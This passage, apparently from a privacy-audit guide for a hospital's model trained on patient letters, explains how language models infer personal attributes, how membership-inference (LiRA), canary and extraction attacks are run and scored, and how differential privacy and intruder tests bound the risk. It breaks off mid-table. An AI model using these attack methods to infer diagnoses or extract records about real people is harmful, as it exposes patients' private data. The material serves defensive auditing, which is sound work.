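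Staab and colleagues began this line of research in 2023. According to *SPARC* (2026), they used 520 real Reddit profiles, annotated by hand for eight attributes, and showed that models could infer these attributes without having memorised the text. The profiles were too sensitive to publish, so other researchers later built a public substitute, SynthPAI, which contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people.

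Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested Staab's method with GPT-4o in *GraphProfiler*. The method puts a person's whole history into one prompt. On SynthPAI, it got 88.7% of 700 attributes right. They also tested it on 208 real Reddit users who had written 93,591 comments. They took the true ages and sexes from the labels that users display beside their names, and filtered out comments that stated either directly. The method scored 92.1%, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

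Their own method first turns each history into a network of linked facts. It scored lower, at 84.6%, but made a prediction for everyone and cited the posts behind each prediction, typically about 3% of a person's history. A model given only the cited posts still got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. Random guesses about sex would be right about half the time, so the model presumably declined to answer in most of the cases with random posts. If the clues in patients' letters are as concentrated, the hospital could reduce the risk considerably by editing a few sentences per patient.

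An intruder may not even need to collect the text. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave web-browsing models only usernames from X (formerly Twitter) and asked for each user's age, gender, social class and politics. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* reports moderate to high accuracy for 1,384 people, measured against their own survey answers.

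Lee (2026) obtained much less consistent results in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness, and six models had to match the answers to the writers. Random guessing would get a third of them right on average. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right, Grok 4.5 got 35% and GPT-4o got 25%. In most of their guesses, the weaker models attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to an adult.

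Lee chose only three texts, all of which defy expectations, so the percentages don't indicate how often models misjudge people in general. The differences between models are still a reason to test more than one. GPT-4o, which did very well in Khan and colleagues' study, did worse than chance on Lee's texts, while a newer model was nearly perfect.

### Weak points in the experiments

A measured success rate is only as accurate as the labels used to score it. Annotators who read the same posts as the model may make the same mistakes, and they can label only what they can infer. Self-reported labels are better but can go out of date. Alizadeh and colleagues used a survey from June 2018, so someone who was 23 then was in a different age group by the time the models answered. The hospital has an advantage because its records contain diagnoses that don't depend on anyone's reading of the test prompts.

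When one language model writes as an invented 45-year-old nurse and another guesses her age and job, the two may share stereotypes that make the guess too easy. Synthetic accounts can also misrepresent a model's biases. Alizadeh and colleagues found gender and political biases in the models' guesses about 27 invented accounts, but these biases largely disappeared with the real participants.

Many scores also lack a baseline. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines an attack's goal as maximizing accuracy over all users and attributes, which doesn't account for how often someone could guess correctly without reading the text. In the survey that Alizadeh and colleagues used, the median age was 33 and one of the age groups ran from 25 to 64. Guessing that group for everyone would probably have been right for most of them.

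*DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models on questions with no demographic clues. The models often inferred the writer's traits anyway, usually choosing the socially dominant group, but did so much less when the instructions encouraged them to abstain. Where that group is also the most common, these default guesses would raise a model's accuracy even though the text gave no evidence for them.

A scorer must also decide how precise a guess must be to count as correct. Khan and colleagues accepted an age range that contained the true age, and a region when the true answer was a town. That is reasonable if the audit states the rule, but a wide range can be correct without revealing much. Scoring only exact answers, on the other hand, misses partial disclosures. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave eleven models a profile and a limit on detail, such as naming the country but not the state. In *Privacy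 Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, 62% of the violations were partial, such as "California" for someone from San Francisco, and an exact-match scorer would have missed them. The models already had the facts, so the test measures whether they obey a limit more than whether they can infer attributes, but the scoring problem is the same.

Finally, the text may state the attribute outright. If a letter says "known epileptic", the model doesn't have to infer the diagnosis, and deleting those two words may solve the problem. That deletion doesn't help if the letter mentions only that the patient gave up driving and takes lamotrigine, because the model can infer epilepsy from those details. An audit should count these cases separately because they need different remedies.

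### An audit measure for the hospital

Asking staff to read the text and judge what a model could infer would be cheaper than running a test. *Beyond PII* (2025) suggests that people are poor at this. Its participants often thought that models could infer attributes that the text did not support, and found occupation the hardest to judge. The hospital therefore has to run the attack and score it:

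1. Choose an attribute and its level of detail, for example the patient's main long-term condition from a list of ten.
2. Write a prompt for each patient with what the scenario's intruder would know. For the colleague, this is her age, job, family and dates of absence, and perhaps something she has posted online.
3. Ask the hospital's model for the condition, and let it answer "can't tell".
4. Record a confidence for each answer. The auditor can ask the same question ten times and use the share of answers that agree.
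5. Make the best guess possible without the hospital's model, from the same facts, using public chatbots and regional health statistics. This is the baseline.
6. Compare both sets of answers with the hospital's records.

The auditor should check step 4 separately, because for five of Lee's six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time but reported an average confidence of 88%. Measuring confidence by repeating the question may work better, but a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. The auditor should confirm on one group of patients that confident answers are more accurate, set the threshold on that group, and report results for another. Using separate groups reduces the risk of choosing whichever threshold makes the model look best.

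Suppose the auditors test 500 patients, and the model answers with enough confidence for 200 of them. The model is correct for 160 of those 200 patients, and the baseline is correct for 120.

- Precision is 160 / 200, or 80%.
- Coverage is 200 / 500, or 40%.
- Gain over baseline is (160 − 120) / (200 − 120), or 50%.

The baseline failed to guess 80 patients' conditions, and the model reduced that number to 40. With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 74% to 85%.

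The gain is a net figure. The model may be wrong about some patients whom the baseline got right, so the number whose condition only the model reveals could be anywhere from 40 to 80. The auditors have both answers for every patient, so they can count the patients whom only the model got right.

Using the same 200 patients for both also favours the model, because they are the ones it was most confident about. If the baseline could pick its own best 200 and got 150 right, the gain would shrink to 10 / 50, or 20%. Comparing on the same 200 measures what the model adds for those particular patients. Letting the baseline pick its own 200, which is closer to what Francis and Wagner do, measures how much the model helps an intruder who will settle for any 200. The first comparison is more relevant to the colleague, who has one target, and the second to the data broker.

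Neither comparison separates what the model learned from a patient's own letters from what it learned from everyone else's, so the hospital still needs the with-and-without test for that.

### The patients an average hides

The same 500 patients can produce very different results, depending on how confident the model has to be before its answer counts.

| When the answer counts | Patients answered | Coverage | Right | Precision | Baseline right on the same patients | Gain |
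|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 500 | 100% | 275 | 55% | 250 | 10% |
| When fairly confident | 200 | 40% | 160 | 80% | 120 | 50% |
| When very confident | 25 | 5% | 24 | 96% | 10 | 93% |

The model is almost always right about 25 of the 500 patients, and an intruder can tell which answers to trust because each comes with a confidence level. If the hospital made the model answer for everyone and reported only accuracy, it would hide this risk, because 55% against a baseline of 50% looks harmless. The same 5% of the hospital's 20,000 patients would be 1,000 people, if the 500 are a random sample.

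Breaking the results down by group can be just as revealing. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have a rare disease. The model is right about 19 of them and the baseline about 2, a gain of 94%. For the other 180, the model is right about 141 and the baseline about 118, a gain of 37%. The overall gain of 50% describes neither group well. It makes sense that the model reveals more about patients with the rare disease, since general knowledge rarely suggests a rare diagnosis and so leaves more for the model to add. Averaging across attributes can also hide differences, because a model may add nothing about patients' age but a great deal about their drinking.

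Estimates from small groups are uncertain. If 19 of 20 inferences are correct, the 95% interval for precision runs from 76% to 99%, and a random sample of 500 may contain only two or three patients with a given rare disease. The hospital should therefore test all the patients in the groups it is most worried about and report their results separately. If it finds that some are badly exposed, deleting their letters may not be enough. Templ and colleagues warn that removing the riskiest records from a dataset shifts the risk, so that other people stand out instead.

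## Measuring what a model reveals about people in its training data

The inference test on 500 patients measures how often the hospital's model helps someone guess a diagnosis, but a correct guess may be based entirely on what the model learned from other patients' letters. To find out what the model retained from one patient's letters, an auditor can use membership inference, which checks whether the model gives those letters higher probabilities than it would have without training on them. The auditor can also test for extraction by estimating how likely the model is to output the letters.

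### Comparing models trained with and without a letter

An auditor can score a letter by averaging the log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Training on a letter raises its score, so the simplest membership test classifies every letter that scores above a threshold as training data. This works badly because a routine appointment letter is easy to predict and scores high even if the model wasn't trained on it, while a letter about a rare disease may score low even after training.

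Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allow for these differences with a method called the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The hospital could run it on a pool of 40,000 patients, made up of the 20,000 whose letters it used and 20,000 others:

1. Fine-tune many reference models (also called shadow models), each on the letters of a random half of the pool.
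2. Take one patient. Score her letters with the reference models that trained on them, and separately with those that did not.
3. Fit a bell curve to each of the two groups of scores.
4. Score her letters with the model under audit. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.
5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, count her as a member of the training set.

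Suppose the reference models trained on her letters give them an average score of −1.8, the others give them an average of −2.1, and the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. The hospital's model gives them −1.85. That score is about 20 times as likely from a model that trained on her letters as from one that did not. An intruder who thought there was a 2% chance that she was in the training data should now put it at 29%.

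LiRA is a version of the with-and-without test that might be practical for the hospital. Each patient's letters are in about half of the reference models, so the hospital can use the same set of models to test every patient. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 models, which is a lot of fine-tuning but far less than 20,000 separate runs. They also describe a variant that takes less computation and needs only models trained without the target. At a low false-alarm rate, it detected at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

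### Why the average misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Only the first is useful to an intruder. At the hospital, it would expose 20 patients with certainty.

Real attacks show the same problem. On an image classifier, the simple threshold test was right 60% of the time overall. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were. Its confident answers were about images that were not in the training data, so they did not expose anyone.

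Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the share of members the attack detects at that rate. By this measure, LiRA detected 27.6% of members on one image task and 1.4% on a small language model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences. On the language model, an older attack that also used reference models had almost the same average accuracy as LiRA (65.4% against 65.6%) but detected 1.1% of members.

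Statistical agencies assess disclosure risk in tables cell by cell rather than by average cell size. A checker who finds a cell with one person in it suppresses that cell, even if the other 999 cells hold hundreds of people each. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent to such cells is the list of patients whom an attack can pick out with confidence.

That list is unstable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) repeated LiRA on an image task 12 times, changing only the random seed. Of the images flagged in at least one run at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 15.2% were flagged in every run. A hospital that deleted the flagged patients' letters after one run would miss many patients whom the next run would flag. Ranking the images by likelihood ratio gave steadier results, with an average correlation of 0.83 between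 runs, so the hospital would do better to average the rankings from several runs and look closely at a generous number of patients near the top.

### How many accusations would be right

Suppose LiRA detects 5% of the hospital's 20,000 patients at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would correctly flag 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 980 of the region's 980,000 other residents, so only about half of the people it flags would be patients.

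As with the ranking attacks, the share of accusations that are right depends on whom the intruder tests. Among the hospital group's 100,000 patients, there are 80,000 non-members and 80 false alarms, so 93% of the accusations are right. If the attack needs a false-alarm rate of 1% to detect the same 5% of members, testing everyone in the region produces 9,800 false alarms and the share falls to 9%. An audit that reports only a detection rate therefore doesn't show how often an intruder's accusations would be right.

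The calculation also assumes that the intruder can run LiRA, which requires the letter itself, or a very similar text, for each of the million residents. The data broker has only names and purchases. An insurer with copies of some letters could run the test, but it would already know their contents and would learn only that the hospital had used them. For most intruders on the scenario sheet, membership inference is therefore more useful as the hospital's measure of leakage than as a likely attack. The exception is a training set whose members all share a condition, because membership then reveals the condition.

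Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that published attacks also look stronger than they are because researchers test them on overfitted models. On their main image task, the LiRA attack detected 10.2% of members at a nominal 0.1% false-alarm rate. Adding standard precautions against overfitting and starting from a pretrained model reduced this to 0.6%. If 1% of the people tested were members, the share of people flagged as members who actually were would fall from 51% to 5%.

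Jebreel and colleagues also made the attacker set the threshold using only the reference models, since an outsider doesn't know who is in the target's training data. The hospital knows this, so its own audit will tend to give an upper limit on what outsiders could do. The experiments used images and shopping records, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to language models. As Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge, a membership claim that is right only half the time can still be worth following up. In the hospital's case, such a claim raises the chance that someone is a member from 2% to 50%.

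They also found that, across 41 set-ups, LiRA did better the higher the ratio of a model's average error on new data to its average error on training data. As a quick first check, the hospital can compute this ratio in an afternoon from letters it used for training and letters it held back. A high ratio is a good reason to stop and retrain. Because the ratio is an average, a few patients could still be badly exposed if it is low.

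### SACRO-ML, the disclosure control toolkit

SACRO-ML is a free software package, developed with British research funding, for checking trained models before they leave a secure facility. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced it under its earlier name, AI-SDC. The package applies checks before and after training.

The checks before training look at the planned settings, data and type of model, and warn the researcher if the combination is risky. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients by a series of questions. If the settings allow a branch for a single patient, that branch is much like a table cell with one person in it. Catching this early avoids training a model that staff would refuse to release. SACRO-ML's *Attacks*, part of the documentation for version 1.4.0, lists such checks for decision trees, random forests (collections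 of trees) and support vector classifiers.

After training, the package can run LiRA and several other attacks. In the worst-case membership attack, the auditor collects the model's outputs for records known to be in the training data and for records known to be outside it. The auditor trains a second model on some of these outputs to tell the two groups apart, then tests it on the rest. The attack is called "worst-case" because it assumes the attacker knows more about which records were in the training data than any outsider would. LiRA may still detect patients whom this attack misses, because the worst-case attack does not account for how predictable each record is.

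The attribute attack supplies everything in a record except one value and tries to recover that value from the model. The auditor runs it on training records and on test records that the model never saw, and calculates:

attribute risk ratio = vulnerable share of training records / vulnerable share of test records

This is the with-and-without test again, applied to groups. The three models below are invented, and the missing value is whether the patient smokes.

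| | Training patients vulnerable | Test patients vulnerable | Ratio | Extra patients exposed, of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 6% | 2% | 3 | 800 |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 4,000 |

Model A has a perfect ratio of 1, yet an intruder could use the model to work out whether 16,000 of the 20,000 patients smoke. A ratio of 1 means only that the intruder would do equally well with people outside the training data. The ratio also doesn't measure how many patients a model exposes because of their own data. B's ratio is twice C's, but C exposes five times as many patients in this way. The hospital should report both shares and the difference between them alongside the ratio.

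Version 2.0.1, from September 2026, supports classification models built with the Python libraries scikit-learn and PyTorch. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, whereas the hospital's model writes text. Some of the attacks need only a file of predicted probabilities, so the hospital could ask its model to choose among ten diagnoses and use the resulting probabilities. That would test the model as a classifier but would not show whether it can reproduce a letter.

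The other obstacle is computing time. The package's introductory example trains 100 reference models on a small breast cancer dataset, which is quick. If one fine-tuning run takes the hospital a day, 100 runs would take more than three months on the same machines.

### Membership tests on large language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA in full to test whether it works on language models at all. They trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They report AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

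In typical training, where a model reads each text once and the amount of text is matched to the model's size, no AUC reached 0.7, even with 128 reference models per attack. The AUC reached 0.753 for one model trained for a single pass on less text. Repetition also made the attack stronger. For one small model, reading half the texts twice instead of all of them once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were also easier to detect. Hospitals often fine-tune on a small collection for several passes at the end of a model's training, so the single-pass results probably understate their risk.

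AUC is still an average. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) instead measured detection at a low false-alarm rate, with an unusually clean design. The Allen Institute for AI had published a billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B, and the exact order of its training data. The researchers repeated the last stage of the model's main training, about 50 billion tokens, and swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The Institute's own model served as a near-perfect "without" model.

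Training on a document a single time left a trace that was clear on average but almost useless for detecting individual documents. In 85.4% of the pairs that had not appeared in earlier training, the included document gained more than its partner, and the AUC was 0.767. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the planned test detected 3.8% of the included documents, and a refined version that allowed for noise in each document's score detected 8.8%.

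With the hospital's 2% of members, a 3.8% detection rate at 1% false alarms would make about 7% of accusations right. But repetition changed the picture quickly:

| Times the document appeared | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These figures cover only scientific papers, with about 100 pairs for each row, so one or two high-scoring outsiders set the threshold. This makes the figures rough, but the trend is far too large to be due to chance. Hospital letters contain a lot of repetition because doctors copy the history from one letter into the next. A diagnosis that appears in eight of a patient's letters may therefore leave much more of a trace than the number of training passes suggests.

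Several documents together are also easier to detect than one. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 documents in the training data with that of 20 documents outside it, the AUC rose to 0.990. The hospital should therefore score all the letters of a patient with 20 letters together, since testing each letter separately could miss that she is easy to detect. The gain may be smaller for her, though, because her letters are less varied than 20 separate documents.

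The choice of "without" model strongly affected the results. A second official run with the data in a different order worked nearly as well as the near-perfect comparison. The checkpoint from before the last training stage worked much worse, with an AUC of 0.603. Part of the reason is that training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting others. Papers outside its training data gained 0.042 per token, while including a paper itself added only a further 0.023. This is further evidence that the hospital's original model is a poor substitute for one fine-tuned without a patient's letters.

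The trace persisted through later training, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the full official process that turns the model into a chat assistant.

### Planted test strings

An auditor who can't afford to train reference models can measure leakage with a single fine-tuning run by planting test strings, called canaries, in the training data. The auditor writes many canaries, includes a random subset, and holds back the rest. After training, any systematic difference in how the model responds to the two groups must come from the training.

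The result depends heavily on what the planted strings contain. Developers have often used random tokens and concluded that their models memorise little. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) argues that this is the wrong test, because researchers who extract real training data find whatever was easiest to memorise, so the planted strings should be easy to memorise too.

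Their canaries are ordinary sentences with one unusual token added at the end. In the most effective version, the token is new and appears nowhere else in the training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the simple threshold test detected 49.6% of these canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 15.0% of those ending in one of the rarest existing tokens and 4.2% of those ending in a random token. The ranking varied between models, and on one of the ten tested, random tokens did better than new ones (44.2% against 28.2%), so an auditor should plant more than one kind of canary.

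The hospital would have to fine-tune again with the canaries included, which could be invented letters that each end in a made-up code. It could afterwards reset the parameters for those codes. Panda and colleagues say this has no significant effect on a model's usefulness. Canaries test the training procedure under hard conditions. No real letter contains a token found nowhere else, so a detection rate of 49.6% would not mean that half the patients are detectable. The closest real cases are letters with a very rare surname or drug name that the de-identification software missed.

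Measuring low false-alarm rates also requires many held-back strings. With 500 strings, a 1% rate means five false alarms, and a 0.1% rate can't be measured.

### Extraction as a probability

Membership and extraction need separate tests, because a model can show clear signs of having trained on a text and still be very unlikely to produce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 of which were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For the most exposed member, an intruder would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

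Researchers used to test extraction by making one attempt per text, with the software always picking the most probable next token, and checking whether the text came out. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows that this can underestimate how much training text ordinary users see, because they may ask many times and the software usually picks tokens partly at random. The paper instead counts a text as extractable if the probability that the model produces it at least once in n attempts is at least p.

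Suppose a 50-token passage from a patient's letter includes the name of her drug, which is a single token. The model gives each of the other 49 tokens a probability of 99%, but gives her drug 30% and a more common drug 50%. The single-attempt test always picks the most probable token, so it produces the common drug and the passage is reported as safe. If tokens are instead sampled according to their probabilities, each attempt has a 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.3, or about 18%, chance of reproducing the whole passage.

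If q is the chance of success in one attempt, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the number of attempts needed as:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For this passage, 12 attempts are enough for a 90% chance of generating it at least once. Without running any attempts, the auditor can multiply the token probabilities to get q, the probability of generating the passage in a single attempt.

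This form of the result fits the scenario sheet well, since each intruder there has a budget. Take a passage with a q of 0.1%:

| Intruder | Attempts at this passage | Chance of extracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 100 | 10% |
| Data broker, spreading 5 million prompts over 20,000 patients | 250 | 22% |
| Journalist, spending the whole budget on one patient | 20,000 | Almost 100% |

The intruder still has to know the right opening words and recognise the true passage among the false ones. In the drug example, the model would produce the wrong version more often than the right one. An intruder couldn't tell from the outputs alone which version is true, although a colleague who has seen the packet on her desk could.

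Requiring an exact match is also too strict for a hospital, because a letter with one word changed reveals just as much. The same two papers cover a looser definition that includes near copies. The hospital also needs to calculate q with a model fine-tuned on everyone else's letters. If both models give a passage the same probability, the passage is probably template wording or common medical phrasing.

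### What epsilon promises

LiRA, canaries and extraction tests can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. Differential privacy gives a limit that holds against every attack. The definition compares two sets of training data that differ only in one person's data. For any result E that an observer might look for:

Pr(E with her data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(E without her data) + δ

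Here ε is epsilon, e is about 2.718, and δ (delta) is an allowance that developers set close to zero. The formula also applies with the two sets swapped.

Leaving δ aside, e^ε is a ceiling on the likelihood ratio in LiRA. At an epsilon of 4 the ceiling is about 55, so nothing the model does can be more than 55 times as likely because her letters were there. An intruder who starts with a belief b that she was in the training data can end with a belief of at most:

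b × e^ε / (b × e^ε + 1 − b)

| Epsilon | Highest belief, starting from 2% | Highest belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 53% | 93% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.9% |

An epsilon of 4 gives reasonable protection against an intruder who picks a resident at random, but little against someone who already knows that a colleague is a patient.

Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of every example in each training step, then adding random noise to the model's update. If the cap applies to each letter, the guarantee covers only one letter. For a patient with 20 letters, the limit could then be as weak as an epsilon of 80, which offers effectively no protection. The hospital needs a guarantee that covers all of a patient's letters together.

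A privacy guarantee limits how well an attack can work, so an attack's results can test the guarantee. If we again ignore δ, the detection rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-alarm rate. If an attack detects 5% of members with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the ratio is 50, and the true ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developers had promised an ε of 2, this result would suggest an error in their software. A careful auditor would subtract a margin for chance from the estimate before reporting an error.

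Weak canaries can make leakage look much smaller than it is. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same calculation gives an epsilon of at least 1.4 with random-token canaries, which are weaker, and at least 3.9 with new-token canaries.

Panda and colleagues also audited a language model trained with an epsilon of 4, and their attack showed that the true epsilon was at least about 1. They describe this as the first audit of its kind to get a meaningful result for a language model without reference models or access to the training process. For an attacker who starts with a 2% belief, the privacy guarantee limits the increase to 53%, and the attack demonstrated an increase to 5%. The true figure is somewhere between. The guaranteed limit may be higher than necessary, or a stronger attack might close the gap. Until someone finds out, the hospital should plan around 53%.

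### Tighter limits on what an intruder can learn

The belief formula concerns whether someone is in the training data, but the colleague wants to learn a person's diagnosis and the journalist wants to learn a name. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single limit applies to identifying people, inferring their attributes and reconstructing their records.

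They start from the best possible membership test. For each false-alarm rate α, the noise added in training forces that test to miss at least a share f(α) of members. The curve f describes the protection in much more detail than a single epsilon can. The limit for the other attacks is then:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The auditor treats the intruder's baseline as a false-alarm rate and finds the highest detection rate possible at that rate. Suppose the best membership test could detect at most 45% of members at a 30% false-alarm rate. An intruder who would guess epilepsy correctly 30% of the time using a model fine-tuned without the patient's letters could then be right at most 45% of the time using a model fine-tuned with them. The proof assumes the intruder knows everyone else's data, so the right baseline in the epilepsy example is the 30% from the model fine-tuned on the other patients.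 A baseline of 10% would be too low.

The limits on privacy risk that Kulynych and colleagues calculate can be much lower than those from older methods. State-level data from the 2020 US census has an epsilon of 10.6. For that data, a standard calculation puts the upper limit on the rise in an attacker's success at inferring an attribute at more than 99 percentage points above the baseline. A more elaborate calculation lowers the limit to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues lower it to 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their limit is below 0.001 points. Developers who use the new limits can add about 20% less noise for the same level of risk. In one test with GPT-2, this raised text classification accuracy from 52% to 70%.

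This matters for a disagreement about which values of epsilon are worth having. Jebreel and colleagues call a privacy budget meaningful when epsilon is at most 1, but object that such values make a model less useful. Kulynych and colleagues argue that even values around 10 can protect people in some circumstances. The stricter view looks right under the belief formula, which lets a 2% suspicion become near certainty at an epsilon of 10, but that formula uses only epsilon, and the full curve can rule out much of what it allows. Still, a possible rise of 52 points is large, and the small figure applies only when the secret is very hard to guess to begin with.

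The hospital should therefore ask its developers for the curve as well as epsilon, and read the curve at the baseline of each intruder on the scenario sheet. The limit applies to the intruder's average success over many possible targets and training runs, so an intruder making one guess about one patient can still be more certain than the limit suggests.

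## Running an intruder test with people and with models

Each measurement so far tests one part of an attack, such as extracting a letter or matching it to a name. A real intruder has to complete every part, and may get stuck on one the auditor expected to be easy or find a shortcut that nobody thought to measure. In an intruder test, people or programs attempt the whole attack before the release, and someone who has the correct answers checks their claims.

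*The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) divides an intruder test into four stages. The testers gather information about their targets, put it into the same terms as the released data, attack, and verify the results. Gathering usually takes the most work, and testers in one case spent about three person-months on 100 people. Because the tests take so much work, the paper recommends them only for new kinds of data, where agencies find it hard to calibrate their usual risk measures. A language model trained on patients' letters surely counts as a new kind of data.

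### The abortion statistics case

In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a British anti-abortion group, asked the Department of Health for abortion statistics by type of abnormality. The department refused to release any count from one to nine because it worried that small numbers could reveal something about individuals. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the detailed figures were not personal data. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013) write in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* that the department lost largely because it had no practical evidence that anyone could be re-identified.

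The ICO cited the case the following year when it first recommended the motivated intruder test. According to the Government Analysis Function, officials now often use intruder testing to examine freedom of information requests for specific figures.

### Why the census tolerates some correct identifications

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) was preparing to publish the 2011 census for areas with as few as 40 households, including counts of a single person. It protected those people by record swapping. Before making any tables, staff looked for households that stood out and swapped some of them with similar households elsewhere. Shlomo, Tudor and Groom, who developed the method, point out that an agency has to swap records only once, because it then makes every table from the altered records.

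The public knows that ONS swaps records, but not which ones. A table may show one widowed farm worker under 30 in a neighbourhood. A reader who knows such a man can't be sure whether the count refers to him or to someone whose record ONS swapped in from another place.

The government had promised that no statistics would identify anyone "with a high degree of confidence". The registrars general, the officials responsible for the UK's censuses, agreed to allow counts of one as long as there was "sufficient uncertainty" about whether they were real. "Sufficient uncertainty" has no agreed numerical meaning, but Tudor and colleagues took it to require at least that most claims to have identified someone should be wrong.

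Computer security testers apply a stricter standard: a defence fails if a tester breaks into the protected database even once, because the tester can see that the attack worked and can repeat it. Census tables show many true counts of one alongside false ones, so some guesses are bound to be right. People are protected only as long as the guesser can't tell which guesses are right. ONS therefore judged its tables by the percentage of claims that were correct.

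The hospital can't adopt this standard unchanged. Its model also mixes true and false statements, but nobody designed the errors or knows how common they are for the patients who stand out most. An intruder can also question the model again in different words, which a reader of a fixed table can't do. And a claim that is right 45% of the time matters much more if it is about HIV than about someone's industry.

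### The 2011 census test

The tables were unpublished, so everyone who handled them needed clearance for material classified as Secret. That ruled out students, who had taken part in earlier British tests. ONS instead recruited 18 people, ranging from administrative officers to directors. All but one were its own staff, and only two had much experience of disclosure control.

Each intruder chose an area to investigate, and many chose the one they lived in. They had a 20-minute briefing, then about three and a half hours with one laptop that held the census tables and another with internet access. ONS had picked 89 tables that it expected to be the riskiest. It also offered each intruder up to £50 for websites that sell personal details. The intruders had four tasks:

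1. Find themselves or their own household.
2. Find someone they knew, individually or within a group, and that person's characteristics.
3. Start with public information about someone, find them in a table and learn something new.
4. Start with a table, pick out a person or group, and link them to public information.

For each claim, an intruder wrote down a name and address, the table and cell, and how confident they were. Checkers traced the cell to the records behind it, then to the scanned census form, and compared the names. If ONS had swapped the person for a similar one, the claim counted as wrong even though the description fitted. This rule makes the tables look slightly safer than they are. ONS defended it by arguing that anything further the intruder inferred would probably be wrong too.

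The intruders made more than 50 claims. Two people made none, and nobody made more than eight.

| How sure the intruder was | Share of those claims that were right |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| Below 20% | None |

Tudor and colleagues withheld exact counts to protect the intruders, but their percentages imply that about 45% of all claims were right. Claims about the intruder's own household or family were right 61% of the time, compared with 36% for claims about neighbours. All but one of the claims concerned someone the intruder knew. Only one intruder made a claim by linking information from the internet to a table, and that claim was wrong. Some intruders failed to find themselves, typically because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form.

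Five of the seven tables that produced the most claims included both age and sex. ONS used the results to decide which tables to review first before finalising their format, but it made only very minor amendments. An earlier test led to a bigger change in a release. After students matched an offender named on a local news site to the Ministry of Justice's reoffending data, the ministry published the data in less detail.

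ONS concluded that the tables were safe enough. The test supports this well for strangers, whom the intruders hardly ever found, but less well for acquaintances. In the 60–79% band, two thirds of the claims were right, which fails the minimum standard that most should be wrong. The 47% in the top band is reassuring but is based on few claims. If there were 15 claims and 7 were right, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

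The test provided the least evidence about attribute disclosure, the main concern for 2011. Very few intruders learned anything new about anyone, but Tudor and colleagues admit that some may have stopped looking once they found a person they recognised.

### A simulated attack on two surveys

ONS also shares files from its social surveys with researchers who sign a licence. When it was considering whether to publish some of these files for anyone to use, it commissioned a simulated attack. Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *End User Licence to Open Government Data?*, assumed that the intruder knows the target took part in the survey, because someone who knows this about a neighbour or friend can probably get the file once it is public.

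ONS drew 50 respondents at random from each of two surveys, the Labour Force Survey and the Living Costs and Food Survey. It left out anyone who had not consented to further research and anyone who lived near the researchers. The team received names, addresses and phone numbers for the first survey, but only addresses for the second. They searched the web for about three hours per target, then spent another three to five hours on each of the 20 who were easiest to find. They also bought data on the same addresses from a marketing company. All this cost about £13 per target, excluding the researchers' time.

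One researcher then compared the results with the survey files by hand. When two records fitted, he could look for a column where they differed and search the web again for that detail. He rated his confidence in every match before ONS checked it.

| Information used | Correct single matches, of 50 targets | Wrong single matches |
|---|---|---|
| Labour Force Survey: open web | 6 | 0 |
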